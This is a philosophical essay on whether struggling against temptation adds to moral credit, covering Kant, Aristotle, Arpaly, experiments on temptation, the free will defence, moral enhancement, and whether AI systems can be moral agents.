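In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a grocer who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing, but Kant thinks his act has no moral worth because he doesn't do it from duty. Barbara Herman, whom Arpaly quotes, explains that someone who acts from duty has an interest in acting rightly, so it is no accident that the act is right. The grocer's act is right by accident. Arpaly thinks it would still be an accident in a world where honesty always paid and he never cheated anyone, just as a man who reads *Lolita* for the scandal only happens to be reading a great novel.

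Kant then describes a man who has always enjoyed helping people, until grief destroys his sympathy for them. He drags himself out of his misery and helps someone anyway, purely from duty. Kant says this is the first time his help has genuine moral worth.

Many readers conclude that Kant makes struggle a condition of worth. MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, reads him as saying that acting virtuously means acting against inclination. Long disagrees, and thinks Kant treats the struggle only as a sign of the man's motive. While the man still enjoyed helping, nobody could easily tell whether duty or enjoyment moved him. Once the enjoyment was gone, duty was the obvious explanation. Similarly, turning off the other lights makes it easier to see whether a torch works, but the torch doesn't need darkness to work.

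Long's interpretation seems better. Kant contrasts the grieving man with his earlier self, who helped from sympathy. That contrast doesn't imply that someone who felt sympathy but acted from duty would deserve no credit. Long also points out that Kant thinks people have a duty to learn to take pleasure in doing what duty requires, which would be strange if the pleasure took away their moral worth. Kant even describes a perfect will, which he calls holy, as having no contrary desires to overcome.

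On Kant's view, struggle isn't enough for moral worth either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998) gives the example of people whose love for a relative trapped in a burning house overcomes their selfish urge to run away. They struggle hard, but they act from love rather than duty. Most people would rather have relatives who rescued them out of love, which is a good reason to doubt that duty is the only motive that deserves credit. Kantians reply that the rescuers may have earned credit earlier, if they cultivated their affection from a sense of duty.

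### Aristotle on virtue and continence

Aristotle ranks the virtuous person above the continent one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. Suppose two drivers at a party both refuse a third glass of wine. One badly wants it and has to force himself to say no, while the other has had enough and is happy to stop. For Aristotle, the second driver has the better character, because virtue includes having the right feelings as well as doing the right thing.

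A pleasant temperament is not enough, however. As MacIntyre explains, Aristotle thinks that people who are good-natured by luck, without training or principle, will be controlled by their emotions. For example, a soft-hearted teacher might raise a failing student's mark out of pity. A virtuous teacher's kindness comes from long practice and good judgement, so it doesn't lead her to be unfair to the rest of the class.

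Long argues that Aristotle doesn't fully accept the Unity conception either, because Aristotle expects courageous people to feel fear even of dangers they are right to face. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a life should be afraid of the fire, since being burned really is bad. The ancient Stoics would say the rescuer has no reason to fear what she ought to face. Long sides with Aristotle and borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Stohr about an officer who has to tell families that a soldier has died. The officer should feel some reluctance, and we would be appalled if he whistled on his way to the door.

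Long therefore thinks a temptation can be good to feel when doing right means giving up something of real value, but that other temptations are only bad. He imagines constantly wanting to kidnap people and torture them to death in his basement, as intensely as a man dying of thirst wants water, but always resisting because he knows it would be wrong. The Overcoming conception implies that he would be a moral hero, because he resists far more than most people have to. Long expects his readers to be horrified instead. People lose nothing worth having when they give up a chance to torture someone, so a good person would feel no regret about it.

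The example is convincing about the man's character, since nobody would want to be like him, but less convincing about how much credit he deserves. Someone could have a terrible character through no fault of his own and still deserve enormous credit for never acting on it. Long allows that the man may deserve credit for resisting, and suggests that being in bad moral health may be different from deserving blame.

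### Is being free of temptation just good luck?

The best reason for giving extra credit to those who struggle is that people don't choose most of their temptations. Ludwig Wittgenstein said that the philosopher G. E. Moore was loveably innocent and free of vanity, but deserved no credit for it because he had never had to fight for his innocence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same thought to people who, through no fault of their own, are tempted to commit serious crimes. If credit should depend on what people do and not on luck, those who resist such temptations may earn credit that the rest of us, who were lucky enough not to face them, do not.

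Long has two replies. The first is that ease now may come from past effort. A hurdler who clears every hurdle gracefully has trained for years, and a woman who no longer loses her temper may have worked just as hard on it. This is a good reply for people who have changed themselves, but it doesn't help Moore. As Long admits, most people have never had to overcome a desire to torture anyone, so they can't claim credit for being free of it.

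His second reply is that an untempted person may be someone who would have resisted temptation. He finds this idea in the *Magna Moralia*, which may not be by Aristotle. The *Magna Moralia* calls the temperate person continent in the sense that she could master bad appetites if she had them. This reply helps distinguish people whose honesty is robust from those who have never been tested. However, it seems to be about character more than credit, since we don't credit everyone who would have rescued a drowning child if they had been at the lake.

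### Where the difficulty comes from

According to a summary of Philippa Foot's essay *Virtues and Vices*, the difficulty of a good act adds to a person's virtue if it comes from her circumstances, but shows that she lacks virtue if it comes from a flaw in her character. Poverty makes it harder to be honest, so a poor person's honesty is especially admirable. But being tempted to steal shows that a person isn't honest enough.

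One objection is that poverty makes honesty harder by making people want to steal, so the same temptation would both add to a poor woman's virtue and count against it. Foot can answer that wanting money is different from wanting to steal it. A poor woman who finds $300 may be pained to think of the rent she could pay with it, yet not seriously consider keeping money that belongs to someone else. Honesty is very hard for her because she needs the money, even though she isn't tempted to be dishonest. In practice people often have both desires, so it may be hard to say how much of someone's difficulty comes from her situation and how much from her character.

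Arpaly's theory explains why the source of the difficulty matters. She thinks people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more credit the more deeply they care about those reasons. Struggle isn't required, but it can be evidence of how much someone cares, because the more you care about something, the more it takes to stop you.

Arpaly compares three people who give to charity. One would keep giving even through severe depression. Another gives only when she has no serious worries of her own. A third gives on a whim, because the charity happens to call when her credit card is within reach. All three give for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most credit because she cares most. Her difficulty comes from depression. Kant describes a cold man who has to force himself to help people even when he has no troubles of his own. Arpaly thinks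 this man's difficulty probably shows that he is half-hearted, although she allows that a man can seem cold, even to himself, and still care.

The same reasoning applies to blame. Someone who is unkind while grieving deserves less blame than someone who is unkind on a cheerful day, because it takes less indifference to behave badly when behaving well is hard. Arpaly suggests that hiding Jews from the Nazis may have been a duty, but that it took such rare moral concern that people who failed to do it were not particularly blameworthy.

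Arpaly also disagrees with Kant about whether people must know that they are acting rightly. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he struggles with his conscience because he sincerely believes that this is stealing and that he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this matters more to him than what he was taught. If the struggle itself earned credit, a boy who overcame his affection for Jim and turned him in would deserve some too.

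### Two people return a wallet

Suppose Rosa and Martin each find a lost wallet containing $300. Rosa is behind with her rent. She badly wants to keep the money and argues with herself all evening, then returns it because it would be wrong to keep it and the owner may need it. Martin is comfortably off and returns the wallet for the same reasons, without ever thinking of keeping it.

Kant would give Rosa and Martin credit if they both acted from duty, though we can be more confident that Rosa did. Aristotle would rank Martin higher if he really is honest. But Martin might just be rich enough not to care about $300, in which case his lack of temptation is weak evidence about his character.

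Under Foot's distinction, Rosa's poverty makes her honesty more admirable, but her temptation to steal suggests that it is incomplete. Someone as poor as Rosa who never considered keeping the money would show more virtue than either Rosa or Martin. Arpaly would say that Rosa must care a fair amount about doing right, since her concern outweighed her need for rent money. Martin needed to care only a little to return the wallet. He deserves as much credit as Rosa if he cares as much as she does, but returning the wallet doesn't prove that he does.

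Now suppose Rosa has plenty of money. The wallet contains the owner's only photographs of his dead wife, and Rosa wants to keep it because she would enjoy imagining his misery. She struggles all evening and again returns it because keeping it would be wrong.

| View | Rosa is poor and wants the money | Rosa wants the owner to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | As much credit as Martin, if duty moved them both | No change |
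| Aristotle | Continent, so below Martin if he is truly honest | Further below Martin |
| Foot | More credit for her poverty, but her temptation shows a flaw | All the difficulty now comes from a flaw |
| Arpaly | Probably more credit than Martin, if his concern is weaker | Probably less credit than before |

Kant's verdict stays the same because it depends only on Rosa's motive for returning the wallet. Foot's verdict changes most clearly, because Rosa's circumstances no longer make honesty hard.

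Arpaly's theory is harder to apply to the cruel case. She regards a desire to make someone suffer for its own sake as ill will. Such a desire conflicts with moral concern by nature, whereas a need for rent money only happens to conflict with it. This suggests Rosa now deserves less credit. But if her cruel urge is very strong, she must also care a lot about doing right to resist it. Arpaly could reasonably say that Rosa deserves considerable credit for returning the wallet but is still a worse person than Martin.

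### Experiments on temptation and effort

*When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016), by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, reports four studies of how children and adults judge similar cases. In the first, 65 children aged 3 to 5 and 61 adults heard about two children who kept a promise to tidy up toys or dishes, though one was tempted to break it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, 69% of the adults gave a prize for "doing something good" to the tempted child, while 78% of the children gave it to the one who had found it easy. Later studies included children up to age 8 and stories about helping a sibling or telling a parent the truth, with similar results. Starmans suggests that people come to value willpower as they get older and experience more conflicts of their own.

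*Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in adults. In its main example, two women find wallets and return them, but one of them first resists a temptation to steal the cash. In two pilot studies with stories of this type, 74% to 78% of participants judged the tempted person less virtuous.

The researchers then looked for cases that might favour struggle by asking a separate group of people to invent stories in which overcoming a temptation would be more virtuous than never feeling it. They turned the answers into ten new stories and showed them to 350 Americans. Half rated which person was more virtuous, and 75% of them favoured the untempted person overall. The other half had to choose which person was "more good", as in Starmans and Bloom's later studies, and 72% favoured the untempted person. The majority did not favour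 the tempted person in any of the stories.

In a further study, 225 people judged 20 stories about temptations to harm either strangers or friends and siblings. The untempted person was favored by 78% of participants when the possible victim was a stranger, and by 81% when it was someone close. The preference was mild, with average ratings only about one point from the middle of a nine-point scale.

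Effort can have the opposite effect to temptation and increase moral credit. McManus and colleagues describe an experiment by Bigman and Tamir (2016) in which a woman drops her wallet on a bus. Participants thought a man was more moral, and more deserving of reward, if he had to get off and run after her to return it than if he could simply hand it to her. They inferred that returning it mattered more to the man who ran. But in a 2013 experiment by Critcher and colleagues, people thought worse of someone who returned a wallet only after deliberating than of someone who did so at once.

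Arpaly's theory can explain both results. Running after the woman shows that the man cares about returning her wallet, while hesitating suggests that he also cares about keeping it. In each case, people seem to use difficulty as a clue to what he wants.

### Why the results conflict

It is harder to explain why adults favoured the tempted child in one set of studies and the untempted adult in the other. Their preference may depend on what the person is tempted to do. In experiments by Berman and Small (2018), people preferred the tempted person when the temptation was harmless in itself, such as eating pizza after promising oneself to go to the gym, but the untempted person when it was immoral, such as cheating on a wife.

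Mazzuchi and colleagues tested this and other explanations in a 2025 working paper, *Temptation and Virtue*. They wrote versions of the same stories about children and about adults to see whether the characters' ages mattered, since people may expect children to find good behaviour difficult. Participants gave the tempted person more praise in both versions.

They also noticed that Starmans and Bloom had described some untempted children as disliking the tempting activity. A girl who hates playing outside isn't giving anything up when she stays in to tidy her toys. Removing the dislike made participants favour the tempted person less strongly, but didn't reverse the result. Finally, they had 310 people judge both harmless and immoral temptations. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave more praise to each person on average.

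| Temptation | More praise for the tempted person | Equal praise | More praise for the untempted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the untempted person dislikes the activity | 63 | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless, with no mention of dislike | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| Harmless, before any immoral ones | 56 | 23 | 22 |
| Harmless, after or mixed with immoral ones | 33 | 45 | 23 |
| Immoral, after harmless ones | 23 | 24 | 54 |
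| Immoral, before or mixed with harmless ones | 20 | 29 | 50 |

The first two rows come from a study of 328 people and the rest from the study of 310. The type of temptation clearly matters, as Berman and Small found. Opinions about harmless temptations also seem less firm, since far fewer people favoured the tempted person once they could compare these temptations with immoral ones. Someone who has just read about a man deciding whether to steal may not think resisting television deserves much praise.

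This doesn't explain everything, because one of Starmans and Bloom's stories was about lying, which most people regard as immoral. Two children broke something that belonged to their mother, and both told her the truth. Big Questions Online's *Is It Better to Overcome Temptation or Never to Feel Tempted?* explains that one of them wasn't tempted to lie because she wasn't worried about being punished. The other child was afraid of punishment and told the truth anyway. Adults may have admired her for risking punishment, and not for having wanted to lie.

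Zhao and Kushnir (2022), in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They removed any mention of inner conflict from Starmans and Bloom's stories, but one character still gave up something she really wanted in order to do the right thing. Adults and children aged 8 and 9 gave more credit to the character who made this sacrifice. Children aged 6 and 7 did so only when the sacrifice was physical. Participants didn't assume that she felt torn, so people can give credit for a sacrifice without thinking about a struggle.

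The sacrifice explanation fits Foot's distinction and Long's view of courage. Someone who gives up an afternoon outdoors, or risks a punishment, is sacrificing something it is reasonable to want. In the wallet story used by McManus and colleagues, nothing suggests that the tempted woman needs the money more than the other woman, so her temptation looks like a flaw. If participants learned that she couldn't pay her rent, they might judge her less harshly. Testing this would help separate the effects of difficult circumstances from those of bad desires.

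People also seem to approve of reluctance when an act does real harm. McManus and colleagues report a 2016 study of moral dilemmas by Everett and colleagues. In it, feeling conflicted improved the impression made by people who chose the option with the better overall consequences, but worsened the impression made by those who followed a moral rule. Long makes a similar point about the officer with bad news, who ought to feel some reluctance to do his duty.

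None of these experiments can show who really deserves more credit, and the participants in the 2024 and 2025 studies were all American. The results do suggest that people have no general rule that struggle makes an act better or worse. People may also care much less about whether someone struggled than about what she did. In another study by Mazzuchi and colleagues, 141 people judged characters in moral dilemmas, such as a woman deciding whether to smoke at an asthmatic boy's birthday party. They rated conflicted characters nearly three points higher on a seven-point moral scale when the characters did the right thing than when they didn't. Among characters who did the right thing, those who felt no conflict were rated only about a tenth of a point higher than those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

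## Must a being be able to choose evil in order to be good?

A person can be free of temptation and still be able to do wrong. Many people think this ability matters even if struggle doesn't, because someone who could not have done wrong seems to deserve no credit for being good, just as we don't praise a vending machine for giving the right change.

The idea that moral goodness requires the ability to choose evil is central to the free will defence, which tries to explain why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil. Alvin Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence*, compares two worlds. In one, creatures freely do both good and evil, but more good than evil. In the other, "quasi-automata" always do right because they can't do anything else. Defenders hold that the first world is more valuable. They argue that God can create free creatures but can't cause them to do only what is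 right, because then they wouldn't be doing it freely. So if God wants creatures who are capable of moral good, he has to make them capable of moral evil too.

The philosopher Antony Flew objected that an action can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it, as long as the person would have acted differently if he had chosen to. God could then have arranged the causes so that everyone always freely did right. Plantinga replies that he can give up the word "free" and instead call actions "unfettered" if nothing determines them. He can then say that a world of unfettered good and evil is better than one of fettered good. This answers Flew's objection but makes the argument depend on a value judgement, and it gives someone who would prefer a fettered world without murder no reason to change her mind.

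J. L. Mackie asked why God didn't create people who would always freely choose the good. Plantinga agrees that such people are possible but says God can't guarantee them. Suppose God creates a man called Smith who would cheat if left free to. God can let him cheat or stop him, but if God stops him, Smith isn't freely choosing to be honest.

### A God who cannot do wrong

Many Christians who use this defence also believe that God is essentially good, so that he couldn't do wrong in any possible situation. Morriston (2000), in *What is so good about moral freedom?*, argues that this belief is hard to combine with the defence. If the freedom to choose between good and evil is valuable enough to justify all the evil in history, God seems to lack something important. If God is no worse off without it, people might have been better off without it. And if God is perfectly good but can't do evil,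 being good doesn't require the ability to do evil. The question doesn't depend on whether God exists, since an imaginary being that was necessarily good would also raise it.

One could answer that God has a higher kind of goodness, which people can admire as they admire a sunset but which earns no moral credit. Morriston (1985) replies in *Is God "Significantly Free"?* that God could then have given people something closer to his own goodness. They would have been kind, compassionate and forbearing, and would never have hurt anyone. It is hard to see why God would have preferred the people who actually exist.

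Other philosophers accept that God is able to do wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, Nelson Pike thinks God's character is so firm that people can be completely sure he won't. Most believers want a stronger guarantee, so they look for a difference between God and creatures.

Pruss (2008), in *The Essential Divine Perfection Objection to the Free Will Defense*, argues that the difference is that God has no maker. Suppose God created a woman called Patricia whose nature guaranteed that she would always do right. God would then have determined from outside that she would lead a good life, whereas nothing outside God determines what God does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Morriston that casts doubt on this reply. Bonnie Chance comes into existence by pure luck, with a nature that prevents her from ever acting wrongly.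 Nobody made her, but Morriston thinks she still isn't free, because her good behaviour is due to her nature, which she isn't responsible for.

Timpe (2018), in *The Best Thing in Life is Free*, thinks that whether someone deserves credit for being good depends on how they became good. He agrees with Morriston that beings who have never been able to do wrong should be judged the same way whether they had a maker or appeared by chance, but he thinks neither kind deserves credit. People do deserve it if they made themselves unable to do wrong through their own free choices. A driver who is too drunk to steer is to blame for crashing because he chose to get drunk. In the same way, a woman who has gradually made cruelty unthinkable to herself deserves credit for her kindness now. Timpe says the same of the redeemed in heaven, whom Christians traditionally believe to be unable to sin.

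It is plausible that people earn credit for being good by forming their own characters, but God never had to form his. Timpe answers that creatures need the freedom to do evil only to develop good characters, and that God's character is already perfect. That explains why God doesn't need this freedom, but not how he earns credit if creatures can earn it only by having the right history. Timpe is also inclined to think that God is identical to his nature, so that nothing but God determines what he does. Morriston denies that they are identical and concludes that God is subject to his nature just as people are subject to theirs.

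### Mawson and Keller

Mawson (2005), in *Freedom, human and divine*, argues that the ability to do wrong is a power for people but would be a liability for God. He gives the example of a friend who has applied for jobs at two universities and at the agency that inspects universities, which he jokingly treats as evil. While she is on holiday, you open her letters at her request and find that all three employers have offered her a job. You know that joining the agency would be wrong and would make her unhappy. If you hid its letter, she would be certain to choose well and would never find out. Mawson expects most people to see at least some reason to tell her about the agency's offer, which suggests that being able to make the wrong choice is good for her.

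God would gain nothing from the ability to do wrong, according to Mawson. He thinks people never want to do wrong for its own sake. They do it because it seems the best way to get something else, as when he imagines skipping a tutorial to go to the pub. An all-powerful God can get whatever he wants without doing wrong, and an all-knowing God realises this. Mawson compares the ability to do wrong to the ability to commit suicide. In a story by Seneca, a captured Spartan boy killed himself to avoid slavery, but the ability to do so was valuable to him only because he had no better means of escape.

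The example of the letters is less convincing than it looks, because hiding a letter also deceives a friend. If you told her about all three offers, but she hated the agency so much that she could never bring herself to work there, her inability to accept that job wouldn't seem to be a misfortune. And if people benefit from being able to do wrong only because they are weak and ignorant, God could have made them stronger and wiser. In an earlier paper, *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, Mawson (2002) regarded the ability to do wrong as a liability for people as well. He argued that they are stuck with it because God can't create a second all-powerful being. But people can be incapable of torturing a child without being all-powerful.

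Mawson mainly defends God's power, whereas Keller's *On Perfect Goodness* is about praise. Keller compares two agents who both do the best thing they can, one by necessity and the other freely, and thinks the free one deserves more praise. He says that a God who can do only what is best deserves no more praise for it than a rock deserves for rolling down a hill. He infers that a being that is good by necessity can't have the greatest possible moral worth. Perfect goodness is supposed to include both necessary goodness and such worth, so Keller concludes that the idea is incoherent.

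Keller admits that he is exaggerating. By his own account, moral worth depends partly on an agent's intentions, and a rock has none, whereas God acts for good reasons. He replies that good intentions give an agent no moral worth if the agent could not have had different ones. But this is the claim his opponents deny, and Keller gives little argument for it.

His view also has an odd consequence for people. Suppose a violent man works on himself for years until he can no longer bring himself to hit anyone. Keller would praise the effort, but because it succeeded, he would give the man less credit for each later act of gentleness than he would give an equally gentle person who could have lashed out.

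### Credit without alternatives

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. William Lane Craig gives a version of Frankfurt's argument in *Is God Morally Praiseworthy?* (2009). A scientist who wants a man to vote for Barack Obama has secretly wired the man's brain with electrodes. If the man is about to vote for John McCain, the scientist will activate the electrodes and make him vote for Obama. But the man already wants to vote for Obama and does so, and the scientist never intervenes.

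The man could not have voted for McCain. But the electrodes played no part in what he did, and he would have voted the same way for the same reasons without them. So he seems just as responsible for his vote as anyone else. The same reasoning applies to good acts. If a woman jumps into a river to save a child, she deserves no less credit just because a scientist was ready to make her jump if she hesitated.

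Some libertarians, including Robert Kane and David Widerker, object that the scientist has to know in advance what the man will choose. If some earlier sign guarantees his choice, prior causes already determine his vote, and libertarians will deny that he is free. If nothing guarantees it, he can still choose McCain before the scientist can react. Defenders of Frankfurt have invented more complicated cases to avoid this problem, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeeds.

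Craig uses the example to argue that God acts freely although he can't do evil. But the electrodes do nothing, whereas God's nature is the reason he always chooses well. The example shows at most that a lack of alternatives doesn't by itself remove credit, not that people would deserve credit if their nature guaranteed their choices. In *Wes Morriston* (2018), a podcast from his organisation Reasonable Faith, Craig adds that God couldn't have made people essentially good, because only God can be. Even so, God could perhaps have made people as reliably good as the redeemed in heaven, who are not thought to be God.

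Susan Wolf deals more directly with people whose nature guarantees that they do right. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), she argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise doesn't. Saying that someone couldn't hurt a fly, for example, is a compliment. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf imagines two women on different beaches who each see a child struggling in the water and immediately swim out because the child needs help. One could have ignored the child, while the other understands the child's need so clearly that she could not. Wolf sees no reason to give the second woman less credit.

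The asymmetry follows from Wolf's view that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has this ability, and she doesn't need to be able to do wrong as well. Someone who does wrong has it only if he could have done right instead. A man whose upbringing was so terrible that he can't see anything wrong with cruelty may not have it, so Wolf would not blame him.

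Frankfurt's argument seems to count against the half of this theory about blame. If an assassin shoots someone for his own reasons while a scientist stands by, most people would blame the assassin, although he could not have done otherwise. Wolf could answer that the assassin was able to see why murder is wrong, and that the scientist would only have stopped him from acting on that understanding.

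On Wolf's theory, a God who can't do wrong deserves full credit. So does a creature whose maker gave her a good character, as long as she understands why her acts are right. Many people find this second result hard to accept, because the credit seems to belong to the maker.

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane argues that people are ultimately responsible for what they do only if they helped to form their own characters. On his view, they do this when they choose between conflicting motives and prior causes don't determine which choice they make. His main example is a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that this conflict disturbs the activity in her brain in a way that leaves her choice undetermined. Whichever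 she chooses, she will have acted for her own reasons, and her choice will help to shape whether she becomes the kind of person who stops to help.

Critics say this makes her choice a matter of luck. If she could have walked on even with everything up to that moment exactly the same, nothing about her seems to explain why she stopped. Kane replies that people can be responsible for succeeding at something they were trying to do, even if they might have failed. A man who tries to smash a glass table is responsible if it breaks, even if chance determined whether he hit it hard enough. This is a reasonable answer, but the businesswoman was trying to do two incompatible things, and it is still unclear what made one effort succeed.

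Kane doesn't think people must always be able to do otherwise to be responsible for what they do. When he broke with the Church, Martin Luther supposedly said he could do no other. Even if this was literally true, Kane would hold him responsible, provided his own earlier choices had made him that way. Plantinga's essay also allows an act to be free if an earlier undetermined act helped to cause it. So these libertarians require only that a good person once faced choices that could have gone either way, not that she is capable of evil now.

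### Engineered goodness

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), the state tries to make Alex, a violent teenager, good. Doctors inject him with a drug that makes him feel sick, then force him to watch violent films. Afterwards, he feels very ill whenever he thinks about hurting someone. When a man insults and hits him in front of an audience, he licks the man's boots to stop the nausea. The prison chaplain protests that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice".

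Alex deserves no credit for his good behaviour, but his motive explains this more simply than his lack of choice does. He is only trying to avoid feeling sick, and he would happily attack the man if the nausea went away. Kant's grocer, who is honest because it's good for business, deserves no credit for the same reason, even though nobody forces him to be honest. If the treatment had instead made Alex care about his victims, the chaplain's objection would be much weaker.

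Philosophers have debated similar treatments in real life. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that technology will soon let small groups kill millions, so humanity urgently needs to become more moral. They wanted scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would supplement traditional moral education. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris replied that such methods could take away what he calls the freedom to fall. The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one can't avoid doing. He would rather make people better by improving their reasoning and knowledge, since they would still have to decide whether to act on what they learned.

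Savulescu and Persson answered in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). They point out that some people are much kinder and fairer than others, and that nobody thinks these people are less free. A drug that made others more like them would not necessarily turn anyone into a robot. They also imagine a computer called the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts. It leaves people alone when they tell small lies, but if someone is about to commit murder, it changes their mind without their noticing.

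For most people, the God Machine would be like Frankfurt's scientist. A woman who never thinks of killing her neighbour leaves him alone for her own reasons, and deserves as much credit for it as she does now. If a man decides to kill his neighbour and the machine changes his mind, he deserves no credit. Savulescu and Persson accept that he has lost some freedom, but think that preventing murder is worth the loss. This seems right as far as credit is concerned, since few people would let a murder go ahead to give the murderer a chance to repent. A better objection is that whoever controlled the machine would have enormous power and might change people's minds about much more than murder.

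The God Machine and the treatment in *A Clockwork Orange* both block bad acts. A drug that increased compassion would shape people's motives instead, so they might do good for the right reasons. Harris's argument works well against blocking but is harder to apply to shaping, because parents also shape their children's motives. A girl taught to be kind by her parents didn't choose her upbringing, yet people still give her credit for being kind. Kane could say that her upbringing left her with conflicting motives and real choices to make. But a mild drug might also leave people with these, and a very strict upbringing might not.

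Another of Harris's objections applies to shaping. He thinks the feelings that lead people to do wrong are often ones they also need to do right. For example, a drug that removed all anger might stop people from attacking each other but also from standing up to a bully. A juror who had taken a drug to increase compassion might feel too sorry for the defendant to weigh the evidence fairly. So anyone who wants to improve other people's motives has to make sure those people can still judge when to act on them.

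### Kant's holy will

Kant thought that a being could be perfectly good without being able to do evil. He describes a holy will, such as God's, which necessarily wants what reason shows to be good. *Kant's Concept of the Holy Will* (Bresolin, 2024) explains that such a will follows the moral law but has no obligations. An obligation is a constraint, and a law constrains only those who might not follow it. Similarly, a doctor doesn't need to order a patient to eat if the patient is already enjoying a good meal. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) quotes Kant's remark that for a holy will "the ought is out of place".

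A holy will therefore never acts from duty, which is how Kant thinks human beings earn moral worth, but he doesn't regard this as a defect. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he refuses to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law. He says only the ability to follow the law is really an ability, and the possibility of departing from it is an inability. This resembles Mawson's claim that the ability to do evil would be a liability for God, except that Kant thinks it is a weakness in people too.

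Kant's view helps separate goodness from credit. One can accept that a being unable to do evil would be better than any human, and still think that people deserve a special kind of credit because doing right is sometimes hard for them. If so, Morriston's argument refutes the claim that goodness requires the ability to do evil, but leaves open whether this kind of credit requires it.

### Machines without temptations

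In a conference paper, *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, the philosopher Jochen Bojanowski argues that a perfect self-driving car would not resemble a being with a holy will, even though it has no selfish interests to distract it. Even if an AI system always produced the results that Kant's moral law requires, he argues, it would not understand the reasons for them. A holy will recognises the law as a standard for its actions, although it never feels the law as a burden. The machine merely reproduces patterns that people have trained into it, much as Pavlov trained his dogs. Bojanowski calls such machines "shmoral agents", meaning that they have only an imitation of morality. His argument is about AI systems based on neural networks, and he doesn't extend it to artificial general intelligence.

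Bojanowski is right that good results aren't enough, since Kant's grocer produces them too. It is less clear that relying on statistical patterns prevents a machine from understanding reasons. A scientist could describe a person's moral reasoning entirely in terms of signals between brain cells, and this wouldn't show that the person understood nothing. To settle the question, we would need to know what understanding a reason involves and whether any machine does it.

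Manna and Nath argue that a machine can't be a moral agent in Kant's sense because it lacks free will. They say it follows rules that its programmers chose in order to please users, so its principles come from outside. They also say that moral agency requires the freedom to choose otherwise. This requirement seems too strong, because it would exclude a holy will, and a passage they quote from Kant applies the moral law even to an infinite being. Their first argument, that a machine's principles come from outside, is a better reason to deny that it is a Kantian agent.

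Sanwoolu (2025), a Kantian, accepts this conclusion in *Kantian deontology for AI* but argues that machines could still use Kant's ethics as a guide. Under Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Suppose an AI system that sells cars could make a sale by lying about a car's history. If every seller did this, no buyer would believe them, and the lie would no longer work. The system could use this test to rule out the lie without having free will.

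Critics object that universal principles ignore the details of particular cases. Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgement to decide which details matter, and that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can do something equivalent. Such judgement is needed because the test depends on how one describes the act. A seller could propose to lie only to customers called Fred on rainy Tuesdays, and if every seller did that, buyers in general would still trust sellers. The system would have to recognise that the customer's name and the weather are irrelevant. Language models are often good at this, but under Sanwoolu's argument they could apply the test perfectly and still deserve no credit.

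Giving such a machine the ability to do wrong wouldn't earn it any credit either. A programmer could easily make an honest system lie at random once in every thousand answers. The system could then lie in any answer, but its honest answers would deserve no more praise than before.

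## Does depth of feeling depend on conflict and suffering?

A being that had never struggled or suffered might deserve full credit for its good acts and still seem emotionally shallow. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society of such people. Its rulers have abolished families, lasting love and most disease, and a drug called soma removes any remaining unhappiness. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this society and hates it. He tells Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, that he wants real danger, freedom, poetry and sin. Mond answers that John is claiming "the right to be unhappy", and John agrees.

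Mond's citizens do have strong feelings. A monthly treatment floods their bodies with adrenaline and produces the physical effects of fear and rage. John is unimpressed. The treatment makes the citizens' feelings intense but not deep, because they aren't afraid of anything or angry with anyone.

Readers may sympathise with John for different reasons. They may think that joy means nothing without sorrow, that people become able to feel deeply through hardship, that love requires the possibility of loss, or that anyone with several deep attachments will sometimes feel torn between them.

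### What counts as evidence of depth

Suppose Anna says she feels deep grief for a cousin who died. Pugmire would want to know how much of her life the loss has affected and whether her cousin really mattered as much as her grief implies. The philosopher Sue Cataldi, whose view Mendonça discusses, relies more on how the experience strikes Anna and what she calls it. Cataldi thinks our ordinary words for feelings already mark their depth, with sorrow deeper than sadness and remorse deeper than regret.

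Mendonça objects that people sometimes misname their feelings, and that a shallow feeling can last for years out of habit. She would learn more from the story Anna tells. If Anna laughed at a friend's silly joke the day after the accident, she could explain in her story that she was grieving beneath the laughter.

Ratcliffe (2010), in *Depression, Guilt and Emotional Depth*, bases a different account on guilt in severe depression. He argues that the deepest emotions determine which other states of mind a person can have, and aren't about anything in particular. On this view, the best evidence of depth might be that Anna can no longer look forward to anything.

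None of these accounts makes suffering or conflict a condition of depth. A father's joy at his daughter's birth could pass all of Pugmire's tests. His belief that she has been born is true, the joy is strong, it changes nearly all his plans, and it concerns something important. So anyone who thinks deep feeling requires suffering needs a further argument.

### Joy and sorrow

In Plato's *Phaedo*, a jailer takes the chain off Socrates' leg, and the relief feels so good that Socrates remarks how strangely pleasure is connected with pain. Many people go further and say that nobody can know joy without having known sorrow.

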